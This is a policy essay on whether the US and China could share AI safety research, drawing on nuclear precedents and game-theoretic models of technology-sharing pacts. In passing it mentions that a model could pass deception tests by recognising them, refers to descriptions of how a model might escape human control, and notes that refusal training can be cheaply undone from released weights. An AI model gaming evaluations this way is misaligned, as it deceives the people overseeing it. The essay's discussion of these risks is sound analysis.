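Ding found that rivals can easily share simple ideas, but that sharing complex safeguards requires trust and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Engineers placed later PALs deep inside the warhead, so that anyone who tried to bypass the lock would disable the weapon. To help a rival fit such a lock, an American engineer would have to know the rival's warhead in some detail, and might reveal much about American designs.

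Written instructions would not be enough to share a complex safeguard, because an experienced engineer may know which part tends to fail in the cold, or which test result to distrust, without having thought to record it. Another engineer learns this by watching, asking questions and making mistakes alongside someone experienced. That takes repeated visits to places that governments normally keep secret, and neither side will allow the visits if it expects the other to spy. The countries that most need help with such a safeguard may be the hardest to help, because their engineers have had the least contact with outsiders.

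### China's request

According to Ding, Washington withheld PALs from China throughout the 1990s despite Chinese requests, and a congressional report on espionage ended any prospect of sharing them. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, confirms the outcome in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) but dates the first request to the early 1980s.

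In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Hecker (2026) recounts that Chinese specialists there asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), and that Agnew carried the request to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought their answer short-sighted. Their reading of the treaty was also doubtful. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition.

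By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had learned enough about China's arsenal to worry about its safety. Chinese designers had concentrated on making weapons that worked, and relied on careful handling to keep them safe. If a warhead's conventional explosive went off by accident at a single point, it might set off a nuclear explosion, which American designers took care to prevent in their own warheads. The Chinese warheads also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such accidents rarer, and a coded lock would not have solved either problem.

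Hecker's team suspected that Russia might by then have helped China with PALs. If so, the US refusal had only delayed the safeguard, and Russia had gained whatever goodwill the help earned.

Hecker hoped to start with less sensitive subjects and work up to warhead safety. In October 1994 he led a group to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, and his hosts expressed particular interest in making warheads safer. But the State Department limited the new exchange programme to preventing proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it, and both countries brought in civilian laboratories. Los Alamos lost the close ties it had formed with Chinese weapons scientists. The programme's main achievement was a week-long demonstration of ways to guard and account for nuclear material, held at a civilian institute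 in Beijing in June 1998.

Ding's emphasis on trust between engineers explains only part of what happened. The scientists got on well enough to want to do more, but Washington held them back because most officials there worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links with the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

Both sides had grounds for suspicion. With his hosts' permission, Agnew had taken rock samples home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse. The rock around a nuclear test affects how strongly the explosion shakes the ground, so the samples could help Americans judge the size of Chinese explosions from a distance. When five Americans visited the site in 1990, three had links to foreign intelligence analysis. Chinese officials later asked to see the Nevada test site in return, and the Energy Department refused.

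The Chinese were not entirely open either. They told Hecker's group in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. The academy carried out a test that same week without Hecker's knowledge. He now cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who concluded that the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. Another test in the series, in July 1996, did demonstrate the less sensitive explosives, so the programme made Chinese weapons both safer and more capable.

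### How the exchanges ended

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether two American satellite companies had given China sensitive missile technology. The committee soon widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with evidence that China had details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The Cox Report concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) says the committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence.

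A more measured assessment came from a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah. It agreed that China had obtained secret information by spying, and thought this had probably helped Chinese designers focus on promising approaches. But it found no evidence that the stolen information had yet improved China's deployed weapons. It also saw value in scientific contacts, which might make Chinese weapons safer and better controlled. Congress ignored the panel, and American agencies strongly discouraged contact with Chinese scientists. China then broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories.

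The accusations humiliated Chinese weapons scientists as well as American ones. Chinese media repeated them, and Hecker heard that even some of the scientists' relatives and friends seemed to believe the country's nuclear pioneers owed their success to theft. When Washington tried to revive the exchanges in 2003, General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter saying the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not "beneficial". Neither it nor the Obama administration put both words in writing, and the weapons laboratories never resumed their exchanges.

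An offer to share AI safety research could create a similar grievance. If Congress later described the exchange as a Chinese intelligence operation, the Chinese officials who had argued for it would suffer for their openness, and their successors would be slower to accept another offer.

### Fences for Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists or rogue officers might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, but it provided simpler aid, such as training, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material, rather than PALs.

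Pakistani officials had doubts about accepting American locks because they feared that a lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons in a crisis, and that the engineers installing it might be spying. These risks were much smaller with night-vision goggles, which guards could use without letting any American near a warhead.

Pakistan's fear of a kill switch shows that a giver's self-interest isn't always enough to make its gifts trustworthy. Washington had good reason to supply a lock that would stop a thief, but it would also have liked to be able to stop the Pakistani government from using its own weapons. Pakistan could therefore trust an American lock to work as promised and still fear that it might also disable the weapons on Washington's command.

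Washington had its own objections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle than it had been with China, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. American officials also worried that locks would let Pakistan keep its weapons at higher readiness, a form of risk compensation. A general who fears theft may store a warhead apart from its missile, but he may feel safe putting them together if the warhead has a good lock.

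Engineers can partly get around the secrecy with "negative guidance", in which the recipient describes a design and the helper says only whether it is on the wrong track. American scientists used this method in the 1970s to help France's nuclear weapons programme without handing over American designs. Because the recipient builds everything itself, the helper can't install a hidden switch. But enough rejections will reveal the answer, since an engineer who proposes eight designs and learns that seven will fail can infer that the eighth will work.

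An American AI laboratory could use negative guidance with a Chinese one. If Chinese researchers explained how they test models for deception, the Americans could warn that a model could pass by recognising the test. The warning would help the Chinese avoid false confidence in the test, but it would also suggest that the Americans had seen a model do this.

### Engineers who already knew each other

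Ding's example of complex cooperation that worked is the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which the United States and Russia agreed in December 1994. Under it, weapons engineers shared technical information about protecting warheads from accidents, theft and unauthorised use. The two sides already knew each other. American and Soviet scientists had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988 to test ways of verifying a treaty, and Hecker first visited Russia's counterpart of Los Alamos in 1992.

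Conditions other than trust also favoured the exchange with Russia. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, its nuclear complex badly needed money, and the United States was paying to help secure its weapons and materials. The two sides also worked as equals. As Hecker points out, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with China's 45, so China would have done most of the learning in an exchange with the United States. With only four cases, it is hard to tell how much of the Russian success came from trust between engineers and how much from Russia's weakness, American money or the end of the Cold War.

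RAND concludes from the history of PALs that experts may need a record of contact before their governments can cooperate on something important. The Russian case supports this. In the Chinese case, nearly 20 years of contact between scientists ended after one congressional investigation, so contact may be necessary but is not enough.

### Whether anyone thought better of Washington

In each of Ding's cases, the United States was mainly trying to protect itself, so Soviet or Pakistani officials could easily explain the help without assuming American goodwill. Ding studied why states share safeguards, not what recipients conclude about the states that share them.

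Hecker has good evidence that cooperation made China's nuclear facilities safer. When he visited a civilian institute in Beijing in 1994, he found safety and security practices lax or missing. They have improved dramatically since, and he gives early American help some of the credit. The Americans also got a view of China's weapons programme they had never had before. He believes relations between the two countries' defence specialists also grew stronger, but better relations between specialists do not necessarily change what their governments fear.

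In 2020, Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed several unofficial nuclear dialogues with China. He concluded that they had helped each side understand the other's doctrine and view of the risks, but had led to no lasting policy changes and done little to reduce mistrust.

In 2004, Hecker's Chinese colleagues thought nuclear terrorism was unlikely and mostly a problem for other countries. It took several American visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. No one has shown that accepting American advice about terrorism changed China's opinion of the United States.

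Practical cooperation also did not protect the wider relationship. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July.

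In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under strict controls, partly to keep it from spreading in more dangerous ways. The Soviet Union at first distrusted his motives, then started a similar programme of its own. Hecker recalls that Mao Zedong dismissed the American programme as hypocritical propaganda.

Anyone who cites PALs as a precedent for reassurance is relying on an effect that nobody has documented. Sharing safeguards may still have reassured someone, but evidence of this would be hard to find, because governments seldom record why they came to fear a rival slightly less, and much of the relevant Soviet and Chinese record remains secret.

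### Reagan's offer in Geneva

President Ronald Reagan presented sharing technology as proof of peaceful aims. In 1983 he launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. The Soviet Union saw it as a threat. A missile shield was unlikely to stop a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, which could make an American president more willing to strike first. Reagan reasoned that if both countries had a shield, neither would gain an advantage.

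Reagan made this case to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva on 20 November 1985. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), he promised that whichever country developed a workable defence would share it. He also proposed "open laboratories" so that Soviet scientists could see that the Americans were building a shield and not a weapon. In a speech after the summit, available from the history centre RRCHNM, he described this proposal as an expression of "our peaceful intentions".

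Gorbachev was unmoved and said that Reagan's arguments contained "many emotional elements" and were part of one man's dream. He doubted that the United States would share its research with the Soviet Union when it did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. He was willing to open Soviet laboratories too, but only after both countries had banned space weapons. He also asked Reagan not to treat the Soviets as "simple people".

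Even a sincere promise to share would not have resolved all of Gorbachev's concerns. He feared that lasers and other devices built to destroy missiles in space might also strike targets on Earth. If both countries had them, he would still face a new kind of weapon and a new arms race.

Reagan found it just as hard to accept a promise. When Gorbachev demanded to know why Reagan didn't believe the Soviet Union would never attack, Reagan answered that no individual could ask the American people to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence. Gorbachev could have given the Soviet people the same reason for not relying on Reagan's assurances about SDI.

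### Milk factories in Reykjavik

When Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan made the offer more formal. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of 11 October, he proposed a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He reminded Gorbachev that after the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it had offered to place them under international control and had not tried to dictate to the world.

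Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. He said the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. Handing over its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution", he said, and that would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit from it. Gorbachev said he doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

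Gorbachev judged the offer by how the United States behaved when it had little at stake. The United States would not sell dairy equipment to the Soviet Union, so it was unlikely to give away the most important military technology of the age. The promise committed Washington to almost nothing, since it would not have to deliver anything for years.

Reagan would probably not be in office to keep his promise to share SDI. In Geneva he had called it a theory that would take years to test, and his second term would end in January 1989. A treaty would have made it harder for his successors to back out, but Gorbachev still had to guess whether they would do so once a working shield gave them a reason to. If Gorbachev had put the chance of delivery at one in twenty, the offer would have seemed a poor exchange for accepting an American lead in the meantime, even if he valued the technology very highly.

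Gorbachev was not even sure that he wanted the missile defence technology Reagan offered to share. He thought it unnecessary and wanted to stop it. He told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build a strategic defence of its own and would answer the American one by other means.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that Reagan said the next morning that the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest", because technology that everyone had would not threaten anyone. This self-interested motive made the promise a little more plausible by giving Washington a reason to keep it, but it was not evidence of American goodwill.

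Gorbachev wanted restraint that would begin at once. He proposed that for ten years both countries keep to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and test space-based defences only in the laboratory. Reagan accepted the ten years but not the laboratory limit. The Los Angeles Times' *THE REYKJAVIK SUMMIT* summarised the American position as allowing research, development and testing, but not deployment. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final afternoon session, Reagan repeated that he would make the defences available to the Soviet Union and confirmed that his side had deliberately left out the words about laboratories. The summit ended without an agreement.

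To Moscow, Washington must have seemed to be offering a sacrifice that it would make later, if at all, while refusing to make another now. Reagan may have been entirely sincere. He seems to have believed that a shared shield would end the fear of nuclear war, and he thought the laboratory limit would cripple the research. But Gorbachev could not know whether Reagan was sincere, and what he could observe suggested that he was not. In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors to check compliance, but it did not include any sharing of missile defences.

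### What carries over to AI

Gorbachev's comparison with milk factories is easy to apply to AI. Chinese officials can ask why a government that restricts sales of AI chips would give away anything valuable, and they may conclude that anything it does share has little value or serves some other purpose. Washington could reply that chips make AI systems more powerful while safety research makes them less dangerous, but this reply is weakened because gains in power and safety are not easy to separate.

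Safety and capability were easier to separate with nuclear weapons, since a permissive action link does not make a warhead more powerful. But sharing nuclear safeguards could still leak weapons knowledge, mainly through people. Hecker believes that Chinese scientists who visited American laboratories cared less about particular weapons than about how the Americans organised research, trained scientists and checked computer models against experiments. A country that learns how to run a good laboratory can keep producing new designs, while information about any one design soon goes out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons academy as a modern research institution, much like the American laboratories.

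AI safety researchers would face the same problem if they worked side by side. An American engineer who spent six months teaching Chinese colleagues to detect deception in a model might also teach them how a leading company runs experiments and decides which results to believe. Ding's finding implies that sharing complex safety methods may require this kind of contact. Hecker's experience suggests that the contact could be more useful to the recipient than the method itself, and a review of the shared documents would not detect what the engineer passed on in person.

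Sharing ideas about threats may avoid much of this. Brandt and Hecker describe how Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts studied how terrorists might attack and what a security system would have to do to stop them. They worked together from 2014 to 2020 without exchanging much sensitive technology. This worked because China could already build whatever equipment it decided it needed. Chinese AI developers are similarly capable, which makes them more like the Soviet engineers of 1962 than the Pakistani officials of 2002. A clear description of how a model might escape human control could therefore help them nearly as much as American software for preventing it.

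Publishing a method would also ease the fear of hidden access, because Chinese engineers could read it line by line and write their own version. A trained model that Washington supplied to monitor Chinese systems would be more like the lock that Pakistan feared, because nobody yet knows how to inspect a model thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden instruction.

A larger difference is that the American government owned its weapons laboratories and could decide whom their scientists met, but it does not own the AI companies. Those companies also have reason to be careful about sharing their research. Loral and Hughes, the satellite companies that prompted the Cox inquiry, paid $14 million and $32 million after the government accused them of breaking export rules. The concern was that Loral had helped make Chinese rockets, and by extension Chinese missiles, more reliable. An AI company that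 taught a Chinese developer to make models more dependable might face a similar charge, even if it had only meant to prevent accidents.

The pace of AI is what makes the nuclear precedents hardest to follow. The demonstration in Beijing came four years after Hecker's 1994 proposal. The delay did not make the work useless, because a good way to guard plutonium in 1994 was still good in 1998. But few tests written for the AI models of 2022 would reveal much about those of 2026. AI engineers are unlikely to build trust any faster than their counterparts in the nuclear laboratories did, so they would have to start meeting before either government knew which safeguard it would need to discuss.

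## Gifts, exchanges and open publication

Washington could give its pathogen test to Beijing, trade it for something, or publish it for everyone. The choice would affect what Beijing concludes about American aims and who ends up with the test.

A gift is the clearest way to show restraint, because the United States asks for nothing in return. The research goes only to the Chinese government and anyone that government shares it with. But Beijing can accept the gift and do nothing, and the president would have to explain to Congress what the country had gained. Giving the research in secret would avoid that argument, but it would also remove the political risk that might have helped convince Beijing the gesture was sincere.

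An exchange is easier to defend at home than a gift, but it is weaker evidence of goodwill, since a government seeking dominance will also trade if it gets enough in return. However, a well-designed exchange gives each side a reason to keep its word even if neither trusts the other.

### A pact that neither side wants to break

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an exchange of this kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

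In the model, a leader and a laggard build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. One discovery will eventually turn out to be "transformative AI" and end the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. At the end of each period, the leader can give the laggard any discoveries that the laggard lacks. One of the numerical examples uses these values:

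| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| A state does research for one period | Costs it 1 and gives a 40% chance of a discovery |
| Accidents from that research | Expected loss of 0.25 to each state |
| Both states have a discovery | Worth 0.45 per period to each |
| Only the leader has a discovery | Worth 0.9 per period to the leader |
| A new discovery is transformative | 10% chance; the winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4 |

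Under the pact, the laggard stops research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends for good and the race begins.

The laggard gets useful knowledge that the leader has already paid for and tested. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard no longer causes accidents. Either side would lose its benefits by cheating.

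Whether the benefits are large enough for both sides to prefer the pact depends on how many discoveries separate them. In the example, both prefer it only when the gap is two. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader would rather keep its knowledge, because it will probably win anyway. If the harm from losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader won't share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race. Large gaps can work in other cases. For instance, when ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far behind may give up without any pact.

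Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing discoveries works. A leader that paid in cash would keep pulling ahead until the laggard could no longer threaten it, and would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal fails. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

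Stafford and Trager find that the pact can sometimes survive even if one side can't monitor the other. A laggard may not bother with secret research if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do a lot of damage. A leader whose discoveries are hidden could share them on a fixed schedule.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a historical example of offering technology in exchange for restraint. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built them, and the final text of 1968 promised help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But alliances explain part of this, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help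 were more likely to pursue weapons.

An AI pact would leave China permanently in second place and guarantee that the United States reached transformative AI first. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second. A US government seeking dominance would gladly sign such a pact, so China would learn little about American aims from the signature.

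### When the leader offers only safety research

The discoveries in the model can include ways of operating AI safely, but Stafford and Trager do not model investment in safety. Suppose the leader offers only a method that halves the accidents caused by research. With the values above, the method would save a laggard 0.125 per period if it kept racing. It would save the laggard nothing if it kept the pact, because there would be no research to make safer, so the method gives the laggard no reason to stop racing.

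The leader's threat to stop sharing would also not be credible. If the laggard broke the pact and the leader withheld the method, the laggard's extra accidents would lower the leader's payoff by 0.125 per period. The leader would gain nothing by withholding the method unless sharing it also made the laggard's AI more capable, and the laggard would know this. Washington therefore can't easily use safety research as leverage if it wants Beijing to have it.

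The pact would work better if the laggard could still build less dangerous AI, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries build civilian reactors. Safety methods would then be useful to the laggard, and the leader could offer them together with, say, medical AI. But Washington would be sharing capability as well as safety, and negotiators would have to define which AI was forbidden. That would be difficult because dangerous and harmless uses of AI are much harder to tell apart than nuclear weapons and civilian reactors. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised this problem with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who described their debate to The Wire China.

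### Trading safety for chips

The debate in Washington has mostly been about a different exchange, in which the United States would loosen its export controls on AI chips and China would do more on safety. Sheehan, who would reject such an offer, argues that safety is a complex and changing problem that takes a genuine and sustained desire to solve, and that a government treating it as a concession would make only a half-hearted effort. Singer (2026) also rejects "chips for safety" in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, and Brookings recommends keeping export controls out of the talks.

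Mallaby disagrees. He would keep the controls for now, but told The Wire China that loosening them to get a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering". Under the agreement he has in mind, both governments would review models before release and stop companies from publishing the weights. He says the controls have left China only six months behind, so the United States would give up little. He also had about 30 conversations during an eight-day visit, and found that Chinese researchers and executives raised AI safety without prompting. But his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything but accelerate.

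Sheehan's argument is strongest for work that outsiders can't observe. If a Chinese laboratory tested its models for deception only because Washington had offered chips in return, it could choose easy tests and stop looking when it found nothing. But anyone can see whether a company has put its best model online for download. A promise not to release such models could hold even if Chinese officials cared only about the chips, so this part of Mallaby's agreement is the best suited to a trade.

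Chips are an awkward thing to offer in exchange, though. Washington can't take them back after delivery, and the laggard can accept them and go on racing. They would also narrow the gap between the leader and the laggard, whereas the pact in Stafford and Trager's model keeps it constant. Renting China time on chips in American data centres would be safer, because the owners could cut off access.

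Beijing may not want the chips badly enough anyway. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, writes that Chinese authorities would accept weaker chips for a time to avoid permanent dependence on the United States. The two presidents did not discuss chip controls in May, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting relief. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that in September even the chips Washington had licensed for China were not moving.

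Some Americans want to combine safety talks with tighter chip export controls. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under President Biden and wants to widen the American lead as far as possible. Paul Triolo, a consultant, objects that publicly treating Chinese progress as illicit will make technical dialogue harder. In Stafford and Trager's example, a wider gap makes the laggard more eager for a deal and the leader less willing to offer one. McGuire's policy might therefore make China more willing to negotiate while leaving the United States with little reason to share anything.

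Lifting the chip controls without conditions would reassure Beijing more than any safety test could, because a government seeking dominance would lose a great deal by lifting them. Trading the same concession for a safety agreement would reassure Beijing less.

### Small steps, announced in advance

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method somewhere between a gift and a bargain, called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives that reduce tension. One state announces a small conciliatory act, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, carries it out and invites the rival to respond. If the rival does, the state takes a slightly larger risk next time. Osgood's rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes from his 1962 book, also require the state to keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing. The 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives* adds that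 the invitation must not become a demand.

*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports one of Osgood's own examples, from a talk at Harvard. He suggested that the American early warning system could work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

President Kennedy's actions in June 1963 are the usual evidence that GRIT can work. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of Kennedy's announcement negotiators had agreed on a hotline. A treaty banning atmospheric tests soon followed. By autumn the exchange was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching election. The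 Soviets had also begun to offer their own initiatives, which the US government felt pressure to match.

It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, says that Kennedy knew the book, and Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy sent from Michigan. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had also given both leaders a strong reason to reduce tensions, so the episode is better evidence that such a sequence can happen than that GRIT caused it.

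A first step can be too small. In the version of Kydd's model in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, two states meet twice, and each chooses whether to cooperate. A state that cooperates alone loses 1, and both get 0 if neither cooperates. A peaceful state gains 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other, while a hostile state gains 1 and 2. Let t be the probability that the other state is peaceful, and s the importance of the first meeting relative to the second. For t below one half, solving the game gives the range in which a peaceful state will cooperate at first and a hostile one won't:

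2t ≤ s ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

If t is 20 per cent, the first meeting must matter between 40 and 67 per cent as much as the second. If t is 10 per cent, the range is only 20 to 25 per cent. If the first meeting matters less than this, a hostile state will cooperate in it to set up a larger betrayal in the second, and if it matters more, even a peaceful state will not risk cooperating.

People in the laboratory were more cautious than the theory predicts. Peaceful players recognised each other best when the stakes were moderate, but even then they cooperated much less often than predicted. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation, although in theory a small enough first step should have overcome it.

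An AI sequence could begin with the subjects that reveal least about building stronger models:

| Step | What Washington would do | What would justify going further | What would end the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions | Publish its definition of a serious AI incident, with examples, and invite Beijing to do the same | Beijing publishes a comparable definition, and both sides apply it to several real incidents | Either side uses the other's reports to find targets for hacking |
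| Joint verification research | Fund researchers from both countries to develop a way of checking how much computing power a training run used | The method withstands deliberate attempts to cheat, and each government allows a trial at one of its own data centres | Either side hides a flaw in the method or uses a trial to spy |
| Selected evaluation methods | Explain how American developers organise tests and interpret the results | Chinese developers use the methods and delay or change a release that fails, which would justify sharing more | Evidence that they used the methods to train a dangerous skill |

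Singer suggests that in the last step, the two sides could discuss how to organise red teams but should not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. The invitations could be sent through the AI safety channel reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Agreeing on incident definitions would reveal little about anyone's aims, but it would give officials the shared terms and experience of working together that they need before attempting anything harder. Beijing would begin to learn about American aims once Washington allowed a trial at an American data centre, because a government with a secret programme would have reason to refuse.

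Kennedy could have resumed nuclear testing if Khrushchev had not responded, but Washington can't take back research it has shared. It can only stop sending more, so each step must be one it could accept even if Beijing never responded. Bidgood notes that Osgood himself later put much more emphasis on protecting the state that moves first. She also cites Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, who objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaves well in small matters will do so when the stakes are higher.

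If Beijing stayed silent, Washington could repeat the same step for a year or two without moving to the next. Under Osgood's rules, Washington would also continue during a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan, though Congress might not allow that. There is some Chinese interest in a gradual approach. A text hosted by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, recommends building trust through practical cooperation because sweeping agreements may be unrealistic.

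### Publication, and companies as senders

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that countries and companies should share certain safety information even with competitors. Open publication shares it most widely and involves no promise that either government could break. But it also gives the research to criminals and every other state, and Washington can't attach conditions or cut off a recipient that misuses it.

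Open publication gives Beijing only weak evidence of US intentions, because researchers publish to gain credit, attract colleagues and impress customers, and would do so whatever their government intended. A release would be stronger evidence if it broke with usual practice, for example if Washington declassified a test it had always kept secret.

Beijing may not treat a paper from an American company as an act of the American government, even though it tends to see such companies' abilities as American power. Patell and Guest point out that the government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million, and that rivals may imagine closer ties than exist. Washington might also take over a powerful model in a crisis, so the model matters to Beijing whoever owns it. A company's paper, however, reveals something about the government only if officials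 could have stopped its publication and chose not to.

American export law makes private sharing harder than publication. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses, generally do not apply to published information. But a company may need a licence to send unpublished know-how to a Chinese laboratory, especially one on the Commerce Department's list of restricted organisations, or to explain it to a Chinese engineer in California. The rules for weapons technology are stricter. A cautious company will therefore find it easiest to publish, even though publication spreads the research furthest and Beijing learns least about the American government from it.

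A licence could help reassure a rival because it requires an official decision. If Washington publicly licensed a company to share an unpublished method with a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would know that the US government had considered the risk and accepted it. Singer wants the government to work closely with developers in any case, because they know best which details would give away secrets. He also warns officials to remember that the companies have their own interests.

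### What the lagging side could share

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard has nothing to give because the leader already knows everything the laggard knows. But China has more experience regulating AI than the United States does. Sheehan describes a system of compulsory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. He says this system has not dramatically slowed innovation. Chinese regulators could explain what developers must submit, how long a review takes and what happens when a model changes after approval. Americans would not want to copy the whole system, since the early rules were meant to protect the government's control of information.

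China could also share what it has learned from requiring incident reports. This would be riskier for Beijing than explaining how registration works, because records of real failures would show which AI systems Chinese agencies depend on and how those systems break. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials already value safety talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government that expected a conflict would be reluctant to hand over such records, so sharing them candidly would be some evidence that Beijing did not expect one. But Washington would struggle to tell whether Beijing had left out the worst cases.

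Comparing test results would be less risky for both sides. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. When two independently designed tests give different results for the same model, at least one is probably missing something, and researchers could look for the reason without exchanging the tests.

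Chinese companies already share a great deal by publishing their models' weights, but this does little to reassure Washington. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI, so American officials can read the releases as a bid for influence. The releases can also make safety harder to maintain because, as Patell and Guest note, anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

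Beijing might find it easier than Washington to share research first, because it has no lead to lose and its leaders do not need to persuade a hostile legislature. If China published a candid account of several serious AI incidents and invited a response, an American president could present the first US disclosure as a reply, which would be easier to defend in Congress than an unprompted gift.

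## What the United States and China have discussed and shared since 2024

Since 2024 the United States and China have discussed AI risks and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. No public source shows either government giving the other a safety technique. American officials expect them to compare ways of testing models, which would be a modest form of sharing research, but neither government has reported doing so.

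| Date | Official contact | Talk | Warning of incidents | Safety research handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Each side's approach to AI risk | No arrangement | None reported |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Human control of nuclear weapons | No arrangement | None reported |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Plans for an AI dialogue | No arrangement | None reported |
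| September 2026 | Talks in New York, summit in Washington | AI risks and benefits | Both agree to set up a channel | None reported |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails", humans in military decisions | Channel still being set up | Exchange of testing practices expected, none reported |

### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team came from the White House and the State Department, while a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese team. Each side explained its approach to AI safety. The Americans also complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

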